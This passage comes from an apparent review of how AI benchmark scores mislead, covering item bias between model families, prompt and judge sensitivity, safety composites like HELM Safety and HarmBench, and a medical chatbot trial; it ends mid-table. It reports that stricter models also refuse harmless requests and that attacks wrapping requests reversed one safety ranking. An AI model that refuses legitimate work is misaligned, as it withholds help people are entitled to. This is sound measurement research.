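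| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on random items (median) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | +28.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | +16.9 |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | +24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | +19.5 |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

On the first four benchmarks, none of the 1,000 random sets reversed as many pairs as the low-DIF set did. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, about half of the near-tied pairs reversed. Pairs further apart were also affected. Among all pairs up to five points apart, 23.6% reversed on the low-DIF items, compared with 4.5% on random ones.

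WinoGrande showed no such effect. It has only 1,267 items, against 5,761 or more in each of the others, so a random half of it already ranks close pairs unreliably. Its items do have DIF, since the same items tended to favour the same families in both halves of the data, but removing the worst ones disturbed the ranking no more than removing items at random. (The result is somewhat fragile. When the researchers left out the Mistral family, WinoGrande showed a significant excess of 6.4 points.)

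Family differences explain only part of the excess on the other four benchmarks. Near-tied models from the same family also reversed order about 10 points more often on low-DIF items than on random ones. The excess was larger for pairs from different families, by 6.7 points on BIG-Bench Hard and 18.0 on MMLU-Pro. Less than half of the 16.9-point excess on BIG-Bench Hard is therefore specific to comparisons between families.

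No family gained consistently from the change of items. Gemma, Google's family of open models, gained 2.04 points on average when scored on MMLU's low-DIF items but lost 0.51 on HellaSwag's, with the same models in both comparisons. An evaluator therefore can't correct scores by adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each family. If two models swap ranks on the low-DIF items, that doesn't show which is better, because those items aren't necessarily a better test of the ability. But a buyer choosing between a Llama model and a Qwen model shouldn't give much weight to a half-point gap.

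The replication across the two halves is also weaker evidence than it would be in a sample of people, because both halves may include versions of the same base models. An apparent trait of the Llama family could come from a few widely copied Llama models.

### Prompts as groups

An evaluator who sets a multiple-choice question has to decide how to word the instructions, label the options and order them. *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) varied these choices, using 13 wordings, 6 kinds of label, 7 separators between options and 6 orders, each with and without five worked examples. This makes 6,552 possible versions of every question. *DOVE* tested five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

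One of them, OLMo, scored anywhere from 1% to 99% on HellaSwag depending on the prompt. This range probably reflects the order of the options more than common sense, which HellaSwag is meant to test. One of the orders always put the correct answer first, so a model that always picked the first option would score 100% on it and close to zero whenever the correct answer came elsewhere. A smaller choice, the wording of the prompt, also moved the accuracy of another model, Mistral, by 8 points, averaged over all the other choices.

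*Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 dissertation from the University of Washington, treats 6,005 of these prompt configurations as groups, much as an analysis of school tests treats countries. Its method, PrismEval, separates the general effect of each prompt choice from the remaining changes in the difficulty of particular tasks. This is in one way easier than comparing groups of people, because the same five models appear in every group and so no group has abler test-takers to begin with. However, a prompt can change a model's capability as well as a task's difficulty, and PrismEval has to allow for both.

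The analysis found that scores depended strongly on the prompt and that some models were more sensitive to it than others. Only a few tasks had task-specific shifts in difficulty, which the dissertation attributes to ambiguity in those tasks. PrismEval has thousands of prompts, enough to estimate the effects well for these five models, but five models are far too few to show how sensitive models are in general.

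Grading may cause part of this sensitivity. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that programs that look for particular words often mark correct answers wrong because a different prompt changed the model's phrasing. Rankings were steadier when a judge model did the grading. *JudgeSense* (2026) notes that judge models are sensitive to their own prompts, so using one may only replace one source of prompt sensitivity with another. Habba and colleagues matched each answer to the most similar option, which is more forgiving than looking for exact words. Grading errors are therefore less likely to explain their results, though they could still contribute.

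### Chatbots and students with similar averages

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues) compared chatbots with people on two tests. One was a 22-item chemistry diagnostic taken by 931 high-school students, and the other was the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam, taken by more than 4,800 people. Six chatbots, an older and a newer model from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took each test 20 times.

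On the chemistry test, the chatbots averaged 76% and the students 71%. But on item 17, which required applying the conservation of matter to a whole experiment, the chatbots were right 98% of the time and the students 48%. On item 22, the chatbots were right 24% of the time and the students 66%. A teacher who knew only the averages could not tell which questions a student could use a chatbot to cheat on.

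After the researchers matched chatbots and humans on ability, logistic regression flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry items and 10 of the 40 entrance exam items, while the Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 17 and 29. To see how many flags might be false, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random groups of human test-takers 50 times and repeated the analysis. Mantel-Haenszel produced false flags on many items in both tests. Logistic regression produced none on the entrance exam, and most of its false flags on the chemistry test fell on three items that correlated weakly with the rest of the test. Zeinfeld and colleagues therefore recommend excluding such items and then using logistic regression.

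In the published tables, logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel disagree about which group is favoured on all 20 items that logistic regression flagged. The paper treats the disagreement as real, but a reversed label in the Mantel-Haenszel results is a more likely cause. In the logistic results, chemistry items 6, 7, 14, 15 and 22 favoured students, and students did have much higher pass rates on all five.

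The check with human groups also doesn't account for the tendency of runs of the same chatbot to resemble one another. The 120 chatbot results come from only six chatbots, with 20 runs each, whereas the people in the replacement groups were independent. If runs of the same chatbot correlate at 0.5 on an item, the 120 results carry about as much information as results from 11 independent test-takers. Some items that passed the check could still have been flagged because of how one or two chatbots answered.

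### Why totals hold while their parts move

Shifts in opposite directions mostly cancel when an evaluator adds up a score. Suppose that half the items in a 1,000-item benchmark each become 20 points easier or harder for one family, with the direction random. The family's average will typically move by only about

$$\frac{20\sqrt{500}}{1000} \approx 0.45$$

points. Two models ten points apart will keep their order, but two models half a point apart may well swap. This is why a ranking of hundreds of models can look almost unchanged while many of its closest comparisons reverse.

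*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) compares two models with 70 billion parameters, OpenBuddy and Smaug, that scored 64.97% and 64.85% on BIG-Bench Hard, a difference of seven answers in 5,761. Although their totals were nearly equal, one was better at putting adjectives in the right order and the other at logical deduction. Someone who needed one of these skills would learn more from the 250 items on that task than from the total score.

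Prompts don't fit this pattern, because one prompt can shift scores on many items in the same direction. In the PrismEval analysis, total scores moved a lot, but few tasks changed in difficulty apart from that overall shift. Someone whose prompts differ greatly from the evaluator's could therefore get a different average score, as well as errors on different questions.

### Several abilities or faulty items

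DIF may also reflect a second real ability, such as reading in a mathematics test. According to *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026), such an item may be worth keeping if that ability is part of what the test is meant to measure. The four studies differ greatly in how much they support this explanation.

It fits the chemistry results well. Two subject experts concluded that the chatbots did better on problems with clear rules, while students did better on diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations. Reading a diagram is a real part of chemistry, so removing diagram items would make the test worse. However, the experts already knew which group each item favoured and didn't look at unflagged items for comparison, so their reasons may apply just as well to other items.

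A lack of ability can explain only part of the difference in a model's scores between languages. Reading Swahili is a real ability, and a Swahili speaker would want a test to include it. But when a grading program rejects a correct answer in French, the error is in the grading. An evaluator should retranslate faulty questions and keep the ones that are hard because the model reads Swahili badly, but a differential item functioning (DIF) statistic can't distinguish the two kinds of question.

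Zheng and Yang allowed for up to 128 dimensions of ability, much more than a split between, say, mathematics and general knowledge. Their result still depended on how they estimated those abilities. A second method reduced the excess reversals from 16.9 points to 7.5 on BIG-Bench Hard and from 24.4 to 9.2 on MMLU. In five of the ten halves they analysed, the largest number of dimensions they could try gave the most accurate predictions, so adding more dimensions might have improved the predictions further.

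They also tried a much stronger test, replacing the low-DIF items with others that drew on nearly the same abilities, but there were hardly any suitable replacements. Under a strict matching rule, the items they could replace carried less than 0.3% of the scoring weight on MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU. Two language models labelled the content of 250 high-DIF items and 250 matched controls, and no type of content reliably distinguished the two groups. Differences in ability therefore probably explain some of the reversals between families, and these data can't rule out that they explain all of them.

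Either way, the total score is a poor way to compare models with similar scores. If the cause is several abilities, the evaluator should report them separately and let users weight the ones they need. If it is an irrelevant habit, such as doing better when a particular option is correct, the evaluator should change the items so that the habit no longer raises the score.

### Older and smaller models

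None of the four studies tested the leading models of late 2026, and most of the evidence comes from models well behind them. Dhar and colleagues used models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and the prompt data only cover models up to 8 billion. Zheng and Yang had many more models, but these were open models answering older, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. The newest chatbots in the comparison with students were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer versions have since replaced.

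Language differences may matter less for stronger models, at least on easy tests. After the repairs to MGSM, the scores of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 differed by no more than 2 points across the eleven languages. If a model has a 99% chance of answering correctly in English, a shift of 1.14 logits lowers that chance by only about 2 points. On a harder test, where even the best models often fail, the same shift could lower their scores by 25 points or more.

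More recently, Lior, Habba and colleagues found in *ReliableEval* that even 2025 frontier models were sensitive to rewording that preserved the meaning. *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as graders of 153 essays from three British universities. The specificity of the grading criteria accounted for 57% of the variation between prompts for Gemini, while for GPT the scoring strategy mattered most, at 35%. The best prompt also differed between universities, even for the same model.

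## Safety benchmarks: what their scores combine

Most capability benchmarks count right answers. A safety benchmark may count refusals to help break into a computer, refusals to recite a copyrighted song and answers free of stereotypes, then average the results. A company that deploys a chatbot usually worries about one of these harms much more than the others, and the average can be a poor measure of how well the chatbot avoids that harm.

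### Similar averages, different harms

AIR-Bench is a safety benchmark that groups harmful requests under four broad headings. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, collected AIR-Bench scores in November 2025. GPT-5 averaged 0.93 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.90, where 1 is the safest possible score. GPT-5 led by 0.98 to 0.81 on risks to systems and operations, while Claude led by 0.88 to 0.83 on content safety, which covers subjects such as violence and self-harm. The developer of a chatbot for teenagers would probably care most about content safety, so Claude might be the better choice despite its lower average.

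Other averages hide much larger gaps. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, introduced a Stanford leaderboard that takes the mean of five safety benchmarks. These are some of its scores from November 2025, from a second table by the Future of Life Institute (2025):

| Model | HarmBench | Mean of the other four | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
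| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

Four of the five benchmarks are so easy for these models that nearly all the difference between their combined scores comes from HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful help. But HarmBench makes up only a fifth of the combined score, so Grok-4 gets a seemingly respectable 0.84 overall despite scoring 0.40 on HarmBench.

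### Several abilities inside HarmBench

Reporting HarmBench separately would help if its score measured one thing. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, an audit from October 2026, tested whether it does. It used HELM Safety's results for 81 models to look for a dataset that might measure a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four of the leaderboard's datasets were candidates. On three of them, models passed 92% to 94% of items on average, which left too little variation to analyse, but on HarmBench they passed 67%.

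Two judge models had graded each reply, and the audit counted a pass only when both gave full marks. That left 398 usable items: 199 direct requests, 99 requests set in a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

The researchers hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them with item response theory (IRT) models. Some of these gave each language model a single refusal ability, and others gave it a separate ability for each type of item. The measure of error was *log-loss*,

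$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln p_n,$$

where $p_n$ is the probability that the IRT model had assigned to what actually happened on hidden result $n$. The best model with one ability had a log-loss of 0.322, and the model with three had 0.258. Converted back to probabilities, these are typical values of 72% and 77% for the outcome that occurred. The three-ability model won on all five random splits of the data, and it did so with fewer parameters.

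The audit also reports a log-loss of 0.470 for a two-parameter model with one ability. Comparing against that figure greatly exaggerates the benefit of using three abilities. The 0.470 probably reflects a bad fit, because the Rasch model is a special case of the two-parameter model and scored 0.330.

Much of the evidence that HarmBench measures several abilities comes from its copyright items. The abilities for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, while the copyright ability correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. When the researchers dropped the copyright items, fitting two abilities to the rest instead of one still helped on every split, but it lowered log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. Using a separate ability for each of the seven harm topics gave a log-loss of 0.255, barely better than the 0.258 from using one for each of the three item types.

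Copyright probably stands apart because a model can't recite a text it never memorised, so it may pass these items without refusing anything. Suppose Model G refuses 60% of the 298 other requests and never reproduces protected text, while Model H refuses 80% of the other requests and passes 40% of the copyright items. Both score 70% on HarmBench. A deployer worried about dangerous instructions couldn't tell from this score that Model G complies with the other requests twice as often as Model H.

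### Why the flags between developers vanished

The researchers then tested for differential item functioning (DIF) between 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. When they matched models on a single refusal ability, the Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 13 of the 398 items. When they matched models separately on each of the three item types, it flagged one. The same change reduced the number of items flagged by logistic regression from 17 to 2.

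Matching models on a single total score can produce such flags by itself. If two developers' models have the same total, but the first developer's are stricter about copyright and the second's are stricter about hacking, the first developer's models will do better than their total predicts on copyright items and worse on hacking items. Matching on copyright items alone removes the unexpectedly good copyright results, and most of the flags with them.

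The two developers' models may still behave differently, because DIF analysis doesn't show whose models are safer. In the audit's comparison of closed and open models, the analysis flagged no items, even though closed models passed 77.6% of items and open ones passed 50.7%.

Matching by item type also hides real differences. If one developer's models are better at refusing every contextual request, the IRT model estimates a higher contextual ability for them, and the comparison then holds that ability constant. The ability estimate comes from the same items that are being tested, a circularity that affects any choice of anchor items.

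The researchers also set a strict threshold, under which a set of items with no DIF would have only a 5% chance of producing any false flags. Under a looser threshold that gives each item a 5% chance of a false flag, the three item types together still had 50 flags, down from 94 under the single score. Chance alone would produce about 20. Because the groups were so small, the strict test could have missed real DIF in many of those 50 items, but the similarity among models from one developer also tends to create false flags. When the researchers matched by harm topic instead, two cybercrime items remained flagged even under the strict threshold (four with logistic regression), so a buyer concerned about hacking has the most reason to compare the two developers directly.

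### Refusing harm and refusing everything

HarmBench contains no harmless requests, so it can't measure how often a model's strictness leads it to refuse them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included such refusals in their August 2026 study of eight safety benchmarks. They assigned each model one ability score per benchmark and ran a factor analysis on the 134 models, out of 192, that had complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variance in these scores, two explained 69%, and three 77%.

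The largest factor was named refusal strictness. Models that scored well on HarmBench also scored well on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests (a correlation of 0.89). Scores on both correlated negatively, at −0.67 to −0.77, with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. In this group, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more legitimate ones. Averaging the two kinds of score hides this tradeoff. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 55% of harmless ones averages 75%, the same as a model that refuses 60% and answers 90%, although the two would probably suit different uses.

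Averaging benchmarks that reward opposite behaviour also makes the score harder to estimate from a few items. When researchers ranked models using twenty-five well-chosen items, the ranking had a correlation of 0.79 with the ranking on the average of these three benchmarks. The correlation rose to 0.96 after they reversed the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing harmless requests counted in a model's favour. The reversed average is a coherent measure of strictness, but a model could get full marks by refusing everything. An evaluator who wants models to refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones needs to report a separate score for each.

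The other two factors are harder to interpret. The second links TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests. The third, which the researchers call contextual harm, links AdvBench with a test about health. Only these two of the eight benchmarks score replies by matching strings of text, so the factor might reflect the scoring method as much as the harm. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat the labels as summaries, and they say they cannot tell from their data whether there are two factors or three.

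The audit also selected three dimensions, but they are different ones, mainly because the two studies analyzed different inputs. The audit looked for divisions among the items of one benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues first reduced each benchmark to one ability, so a division inside HarmBench could not appear in their main analysis. Their version of HarmBench had 296 items, which suggests that they left out the 100 copyright items on which the audit's result largely depends. The audit had no tests of truthfulness or over-refusal, so it could not have found those factors. The studies also used different judges and different models. Both studies reject a single dimension, but they do not show how many dimensions safety has.

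### The scorer can matter more than the prompts

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (November 2026), Khan and Hadfield-Menell separated two parts of a safety benchmark, the prompts and the scorer. The scorer, as they define it, is the whole procedure for grading a reply, including the judge model, its instructions and the threshold for calling a reply unsafe. They took five benchmarks that all base their harm categories on AI companies' usage policies, collected replies to each set of prompts from 13 open models, and graded every reply with all five scorers.

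The choice of scorer could change the results greatly. The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's own scorer marked 97% of replies to its prompts unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer, which requires specific harmful details to mark a reply unsafe, did so for 12% of the same replies.

A model's unsafe rate varied more when the scorer changed (median standard deviation 0.155) than when the prompts changed (0.099). With that much variation between scorers, a model that averages 40% unsafe would typically score between about 25% and 55%. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison with prompts suggestive rather than conclusive, because the scorer mattered more for only 8 of the 13 models (p = 0.05). The evidence may be even weaker, because the test assumes the models are independent and several are modified versions of others.

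Changes of rank were most common in the middle of the ranking. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two models that had been modified to stop them refusing requests were always among the four least safe. But a model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine of the 13 ranks depending on the prompts and scorer, and a medical one moved across six. A bank or a hospital might consider using models like these.

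Agreement also depended on the harm. Two benchmarks' rankings of the models correlated at 0.84 on average for fraud, but at only 0.29 for privacy. Within one benchmark, the privacy ranking correlated at 0.69 with the rankings on other harms. By the logic of the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a privacy score therefore depends more on the benchmark than on how models handle privacy. For instance, scorers disagreed about replies that explain how a data breach exposes people but don't give steps for causing one.

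Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, show how such disagreements can reverse a comparison. They ran eight scorers on the same 1,040 replies from two older Llama models under attack. One scorer rated 4.4% of Llama 2's replies and 1.9% of Llama 3's as harmful, although this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Another scorer reversed the order (3.5% and 7.7%), largely because it counted refusals that mentioned weapons as harmful. A human annotator found little difference between the models (4.2% and 5.0%). The eight scorers disagreed on only 112 of the 1,040 replies.

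Even the wording of a judge's instructions can change the result. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested one judge model with 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate on HarmBench ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the effect came from copyright, where the harmful rate moved by 39.6 points. It moved by at most 5.4 points for any other type of harm. Judges seem to be inconsistent in whether they count a paraphrase as copying. The separate copyright ability in the HarmBench audit could therefore come partly from the judges as well as from memorisation.

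*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) seems to contradict this. Three judge models rated 141 replies to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall safety estimate, and the wording of instructions for less than 0.5%. But the second figure covers only the average effect of wording across judges. Differences in how wording affected each judge accounted for another 12.4%. Zhang used a single judge, so those results combine the average effect of wording with the effect specific to that judge. Also, about 94% of the AILuminate replies were clearly safe, which left few borderline cases for the wording to affect.

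### Agents that fail at harm

A scoring formula can also reward a model for the wrong thing. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of an agent's actions and label each one safe or unsafe. Its main score is $F_1$, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that labels every record unsafe has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so

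$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 1}{0.527 + 1} = 0.690.$$

That beats five of the 21 language models Wang and colleagues tested, all of which could at least partly tell safe records from unsafe ones.

AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks and scores safety as 1 minus the share of the task it completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. Llama 3.1 8B scored as the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm and was one of the weakest models in the group. It also came last at recognising harmless records on R-Judge, with 4% correct. Some of its safety score on AgentHarm may just reflect incompetence, and it could complete more of the harmful tasks with better tools.

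Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) between 18 models' rankings on AgentHarm and on recognising harmless records. They had at first seemed to find a trade-off, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but a quarter of random groups of seven from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The evidence is much stronger for the trade-off that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found between refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones, because it comes from 134 models.

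In an earlier study, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) compared the rankings of 12 models on four agent-safety benchmarks and found no sign that the rankings agreed. Their measure of agreement was 0.10, where 1 means identical rankings and four random rankings would average 0.25. The benchmarks test different behaviours, so the disagreement doesn't mean any of them is bad, but a developer can't substitute one for another. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, so a developer who reports only a few has a lot of freedom to choose which.

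### What a composite is good enough for

The HarmBench audit accepts that a composite "can still rank overall safety", and good evidence supports this. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page reports that, on nearly the same HarmBench data, a Rasch model with a single ability dimension predicted hidden results with an AUC (the chance of ranking a pass above a failure) of 0.924. A single dimension captures most, but not all, of what separates strict models from lax ones and easy items from hard ones.

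Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, found that a single ability per benchmark reproduced the order of models' scores on six safety benchmarks, with correlations of at least 0.97. This is weaker support, because the ability and the score are calculated from the same answers and would agree closely even on a test that mixed several harms. More usefully, they found that small sets of items reproduced the full rankings, with correlations above 0.90, for models that were not used to choose the items. A developer could use such a set to track a model through training and notice when its overall score drops.

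Rankings can also be stable at the extremes. In Zhang's study, DeepSeek V3 was the least safe of six models under all 12 sets of instructions, and MiniMax M2 was almost always the safest, while several pairs in between changed order. Khan and Hadfield-Menell also found stability at the unsafe end, which is less surprising because they included models with their refusals removed.

A buyer can check whether a comparison between two models depends on how the composite score weights each benchmark. In the November 2025 results, GPT-5 scored at least as high as Grok-4 on all five HELM Safety benchmarks, so no choice of weights could put Grok-4 ahead. GPT-5 also led Claude Sonnet 4.5 overall, by 0.98 to 0.97, but Claude did better on the bias benchmark BBQ, so their order depends on how much weight the buyer gives to bias. A different scorer might also change that order.

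A composite score is good enough for rejecting clearly unsafe models, drawing up a shortlist or deciding which models to examine first, but not for choosing between two models in the middle of the ranking or approving a model for release. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used six leading models to estimate the reliability of a composite of four safety benchmarks at 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. That interval is too wide to justify a decision to deploy, and Gringras advises against basing one on a single composite. Kaiyom and colleagues likewise say that HELM Safety cannot be used to designate a model as safe.

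A deployer who cares about one harm should start with the score for that harm, but it will be less precise. HarmBench has only 56 items on chemical and biological harm, so a 67% pass rate on them has a standard error of about 6 points, compared with 2.4 points for the same rate on the whole benchmark. The deployer also has to check how the requests are presented. HELM Safety gives models HarmBench's requests directly, whereas the original benchmark wraps them in attacks meant to break down refusals. When Kaiyom and colleagues added one such attack in 2024, Claude 3 Haiku's score fell from 0.91 to 0.63 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.85 to 0.77, which reversed their safety ranking.

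## When results do not carry over to particular users and settings

Wrapping HarmBench's requests in an attack reversed the safety ranking of two models. Ordinary users also word their requests differently from evaluators, and must then decide what to do with the reply. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a trial of chatbots as medical assistants for the public.

### People using a medical chatbot

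Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) and asked them to imagine having the symptoms in one or two written scenarios. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Participants said what level of care they needed, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Naming any one of the listed conditions counted as correct.

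The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 answers from each group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group did about as well as these users on the level of care and significantly better on conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant one. If the chatbot users named a relevant condition 34% of the time, those odds imply a rate of roughly 48% for the control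 group.

The 61-point drop is for identifying medical conditions. For choosing the level of care, the drop was only about 12 points, and the models weren't very good at it to begin with. The level of care may matter more to users. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year, and 41% of those users said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

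The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out necessary information; in seven of those, the user supplied some of it later. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Neither user could have known from the model's average accuracy whether the advice they received was correct.

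Participants then had to choose among the chatbot's suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants named 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than choosing at random. The scoring did not penalize wrong answers, so a participant who copied down every suggestion would have been right about twice as often as the actual participants. That participant would not have understood the illness any better, so the score is a rather crude measure of whether the chatbot helped.

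Ordinary benchmarks would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and accuracy on the questions was largely uncorrelated with participants' success. In several cases, models scored above 80% on the questions while participants scored below 20%. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the participants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did well on different scenarios than people did.

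### Splitting the 61-point gap

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the trial's data to estimate what contributed to the 61-point drop. They started from the models' 95% accuracy on scenarios written by doctors and changed one thing at a time. When the models were given a single message written by a participant, accuracy fell 12 points, to 83%. With a whole conversation, it fell another 19 points, to 64%. Participants' own answers were right 34% of the time, which leaves 30 points attributable to what people did with the chatbot's reply.

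Raman and colleagues acknowledge that each share depends on the order of the steps. They add that the first two always total 31 points, but this holds only if both come before the last one. An experimenter could instead have shown participants the chatbot's reply to the doctors' scenario and asked them what was wrong. Suppose that each step keeps the same fraction of correct answers wherever it comes: 83/95 for the writer, 64/83 for the conversation and 34/64 for what people do with the reply. The losses in points would then be:

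| Order of steps | Who writes the query | Message or conversation | What people do with the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer, conversation, people (as published) | 12 | 19 | 30 |
| Conversation, writer, people | 9 | 22 | 30 |
| People, writer, conversation | 6 | 10 | 45 |
| Average over all six orders | 8 | 16 | 37 |

How people use the reply accounts for the largest share in every order, at 30 to 45 points. But this assumes that the fractions are fixed. People might find a clear reply to a well-written scenario easier to use than the end of a rambling conversation, in which case this step would account for fewer points if it came first.

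The 30 points were also calculated by subtraction, not measured directly. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (Raman et al., 2026), a summary for a wider audience, attributes all of them to whether patients act correctly on the model's answer. But they include any other difference between a chatbot's suggestions and a participant's answer, such as participants naming fewer conditions. The split between the last two steps is also uncertain. By the trial's own count, an average of about 69% of conversations mentioned a relevant condition, rather than 64%, which would change the split from 19 and 30 points to 14 and 35.

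Raman and colleagues conclude that better benchmarks could close about half the gap, because evaluators can collect patients' messages and test models on whole conversations. They may be right about the average, but testing with simulated patients already lowered it from 95% to 61% without showing which scenarios real people would struggle with.

### Newer models and different results

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and the models it tested are far behind those of late 2026. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether real users would benefit. Veeva's *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration* describes a trial registered in China that studies much the same question by randomly assigning people to DeepSeek or a search engine.

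Some recent studies had more encouraging results, but they tested different systems from the general-purpose chatbots in Bean and colleagues' study. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which people became less uncertain and used healthcare more appropriately after using an AI symptom checker, a system dedicated to assessing symptoms.

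In another study, 98 patients at a Boston clinic talked to a Google chatbot up to five days before an appointment. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, the chatbot's suggestions included the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. The patients had real symptoms, which makes the study more realistic than a trial with imagined ones. But doctors watched every conversation, and Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) notes that there was no comparison group. The matching diagnoses also don't show what patients would have done without a doctor.

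Models can also do better in ordinary use than in a test. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, suspected that the cause was the exam-style prompt, which made the model choose a letter from A to D and discouraged clarifying questions. They gave 17 scenarios to five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, in that format and as messages a patient might type. Accuracy was 63.6% in the exam format and 70.1% with patient-style messages.

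One asthma case shows how a multiple-choice format can produce errors. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models chose the right letter in 0% to 24% of attempts, but recommended emergency care every time when they could answer in their own words. The two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

This result for asthma is more convincing than the average gain of 6.4 points. Most of that gain came from the two Claude models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse with the patient-style messages. Two of the models under test also graded the free-text replies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had no access to ChatGPT Health, and they wrote the patients' messages themselves. Their results are good evidence that an exam can underrate a model's advice, but they don't show whether patients would follow it.

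### The same answer for different users

In the medical trial, everyone with the same scenario needed the same care, but in practice the right advice often depends on who is asking. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions about health and personal finance, such as how to lose weight without a gym. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them without knowing anything about the user.

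Professionals in health and finance had written profiles of imaginary people with low, medium or high vulnerability. Someone with high vulnerability had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. A judge model, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, on which 5 means safe and 3 somewhat unsafe. It rated the same answers once for a generic user and once for each person in the profiles:

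| Model and subject | Generic user | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
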